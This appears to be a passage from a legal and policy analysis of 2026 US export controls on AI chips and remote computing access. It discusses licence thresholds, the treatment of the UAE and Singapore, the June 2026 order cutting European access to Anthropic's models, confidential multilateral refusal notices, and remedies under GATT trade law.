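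But staying below 758 chips may not be enough. Holland & Knight report that BIS reads its 2023 rule as already covering rentals when a single restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing. A Chinese company that rents 600 of the chips stays well under 12 million TPP but takes 60 percent of the capacity.

| Chips rented to Chinese companies | TPP | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
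| 400, to one company | 6.3 million | No, under either rule |
| 600, to one company | 9.5 million | Yes, if BIS is right about the 2023 rule |
| 800, split equally between two companies | 12.7 million | Yes, if BIS adds the two together |
| 1,000, to one company | 15.8 million | Yes, under both rules |

On the third row, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that all restricted companies receive, so the two customers are probably counted together. WilmerHale also calls the threshold notably low, since the 2025 rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But the older figure limited how much a buyer could receive, while the new one limits how much computing a buyer can provide to restricted companies.

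An exemption covers computing used only to run "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an app shows its users. The supplier must first report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption could let the French company keep a customer such as a Chinese online retailer, but it is less clear whether it also removes the requirement that BIS reads into the 2023 rule.

If the French company already had these customers when the rule came out, and was providing more than 12 million TPP, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS's normal process can take 90 days even without pauses for questions, so a data centre that applied on the first day could reach the deadline without an answer. Legal 500 notes that the rule does not settle what happens then, and that BIS has not stated the factors it will use to decide these applications. A data centre that continues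 without a licence faces "future export restrictions", which could mean anything from slower approvals to no more American chips.

This part of the rule has one advantage for foreign data centres. The French company would apply to BIS itself instead of relying on an American seller, so it would receive the notice explaining a proposed refusal and could appeal to the Under Secretary.

An American court would be harder to reach. Ralls could demand the unclassified evidence partly because it was an American company with property in Oregon. Courts generally give due process protection to a foreign company only if it has property or a substantial presence in the United States. The French company could argue instead that Congress never gave BIS power over computing services. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has this power, and BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because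 it thought it needed a new statute to regulate these services. The argument would be strong under ordinary court review, but after *Esquel* the company would have to show that BIS had violated a clear prohibition.

The French company may also struggle to collect the information BIS wants about its customers and the companies they train models for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give data centres the right to ask for it. If the company can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows about a forbidden use. An honest operator could therefore lose its supply of chips just because its contracts were poorly drafted.

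### Better terms for the United Arab Emirates

The law firm Holland & Knight lists the November rule's treatment of the United Arab Emirates among the new licence requirements, while Legal 500 describes it as favourable treatment that the rule preserves. Both are probably right. Exports of these chips to the Emirates had needed licences since 2023 because of the country's export-control group, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 10 July 2026 that it was easing controls on the country. Since those changes affected the country groups, BIS probably had to write the remaining licence requirement into the November rule separately.

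Most shipments to the Emirates still need a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. No licence is needed if the recipient and all users are on a published list of approved entities. The controls on serving Chinese companies still apply.

A Singaporean buyer with no American parent is covered by neither the presumption nor the list. Washington has suspected both Singapore and the Emirates of leaking chips to China, yet it treats them very differently. American officials worried for years about the Emirati AI company G42's ties to China, until the company promised to cut them. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates may well have offered security guarantees that justify the better terms. But the list shows only which companies BIS trusts, so Singapore's government can't use it to work out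 what it would have to offer.

### When Europeans lost access to Fable and Mythos

The June 2026 order against Anthropic switched off a service that a European hospital or bank was already using, which neither chip rule would have done. This gave Europeans a more immediate reason to worry about depending on American AI. Lutnick's letter made no exception for allies. An allied government that wanted to know why its companies had lost Fable had little to go on beyond Anthropic's statement and the American press.

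The partial restoration of access to Mythos on 26 June was arguably worse for foreign buyers than the original ban, because their approved American competitors got it back first. There may have been good security reasons for that order, but a European regulator had no procedure for getting one of its own banks onto the approved list.

Europeans had worried about this kind of dependence before. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. Those sanctions named the prosecutor, whereas the 2026 order covered everyone who wasn't American, so a French company could have done nothing to avoid it.

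### What governments tell each other about refusals

Governments share their reasons for refusing exports, but mostly with other governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods and publishes its control lists. When a member refuses a licence to export one of the more sensitive dual-use items to a country outside the group, it is supposed to notify the other members within 60 days. The suggested contents of the notice include the item, quantity, buyer, stated use and reason for refusal.

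The members treat these notices as confidential diplomatic communications, so 41 other governments can receive a buyer's name and the case against it without the buyer finding out.

The notices are meant to stop one country from selling what another has refused to sell. Wassenaar members may still make the sale, but they are expected to tell the other members if it is essentially identical to one another member refused in the past three years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 members, goes further for dual-use nuclear goods and asks its members to consult the country that refused a transfer before they approve the same one. That group also publishes its guidelines and control lists but keeps its refusals private.

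Both groups have clear reasons for confidentiality. A front company that learned of a notice could change its name, and governments would share less intelligence if it might appear in the press. But one member's mistaken refusal can lead others to refuse too, as could also happen under Al Ramiah and colleagues' global licensing scheme.

BIS wrote the control-list entries for AI chips without Wassenaar, which decides by consensus and counts Russia among its members. An American refusal under those entries does not have to go through the group's notices, and Washington is unlikely to want to share its reasons with Moscow. An AI group modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes China, would have the same difficulty if China joined. A smaller group of allies could share more. It could also agree to tell a refused company that a notice existed and what kind of concern it raised, unless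 the refusing government objected. The company could then correct a case of mistaken identity without learning the source.

### What trade law requires

An allied government that thinks its companies have been treated unfairly could look to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Article X requires members to promptly publish their trade rules, including export restrictions, so that governments and traders can learn them. It also requires members to administer those rules in a "uniform, impartial and reasonable manner" and to provide independent tribunals or procedures that can promptly correct administrative decisions on customs matters.

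On paper this comes close to published criteria and independent review. It contains much less than that for an individual applicant:

- The duty to publish covers rules "of general application". In a 1998 dispute over European poultry imports, the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body accepted that a licence issued to a particular company is not such a rule. A BIS refusal, or a letter about one company's chip, would probably fall outside it too.
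- Members need not disclose confidential information if that would impede law enforcement, harm the public interest or prejudice a company's legitimate commercial interests.
- Article X forbids governments to enforce certain new restrictions before they publish them, but that ban covers imports and not exports.
- The duty to provide review concerns "customs matters", and it is uncertain whether export licensing counts.

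The duty to administer rules reasonably may be more useful. The United States, the EU and Mexico used it against China, which allocated export quotas for raw materials partly by each company's "operation capacity" without defining the term. In 2011 a WTO panel agreed that this was unfair to applicants, because officials could apply such a vague test differently to different companies. The Appellate Body later set the finding aside because the complaint had not been specific enough, so it isn't a binding precedent. But Washington would find it awkward to defend BIS's use of an undefined test for chips after challenging China's use of one for minerals.

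GATT covers goods, so none of this would have helped Europeans who lost access to Fable over the internet. The equivalent treaty on services also imposes publication and review duties, but it mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell into a market, and here the seller was American.

The larger obstacle is Article XXI, the security exception, which allows a member to withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. A separate part lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or other supplies for a military, or if the member takes it during a war or another international emergency.

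The United States has long argued that each country judges for itself whether the security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to it, though the country has wide freedom to decide what is necessary. In 2022 another panel ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium in a case brought by Norway. It did not accept that the circumstances behind the tariffs amounted to an emergency in international relations.

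For chips going to China, the United States could rely on the clause about military supplies. It would find it harder to defend refusing chips to a French or Singaporean data centre with no Chinese customers, because it would have to connect the refusal to a military user or an emergency. But the separate clause on information might let it keep the evidence secret, and a panel couldn't easily test the connection without seeing that evidence. European judges faced much the same problem in *Kadi II*, but they had the power to annul the measure, which a panel lacks.

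A win might not achieve much either. The Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, as the United States did over its steel tariffs. Only governments can bring cases, and Singapore's might decide that one data centre's order isn't worth a quarrel with the United States. Singapore's free trade agreement with the United States also provides for publication and review of administrative decisions, but it too has a security exception.
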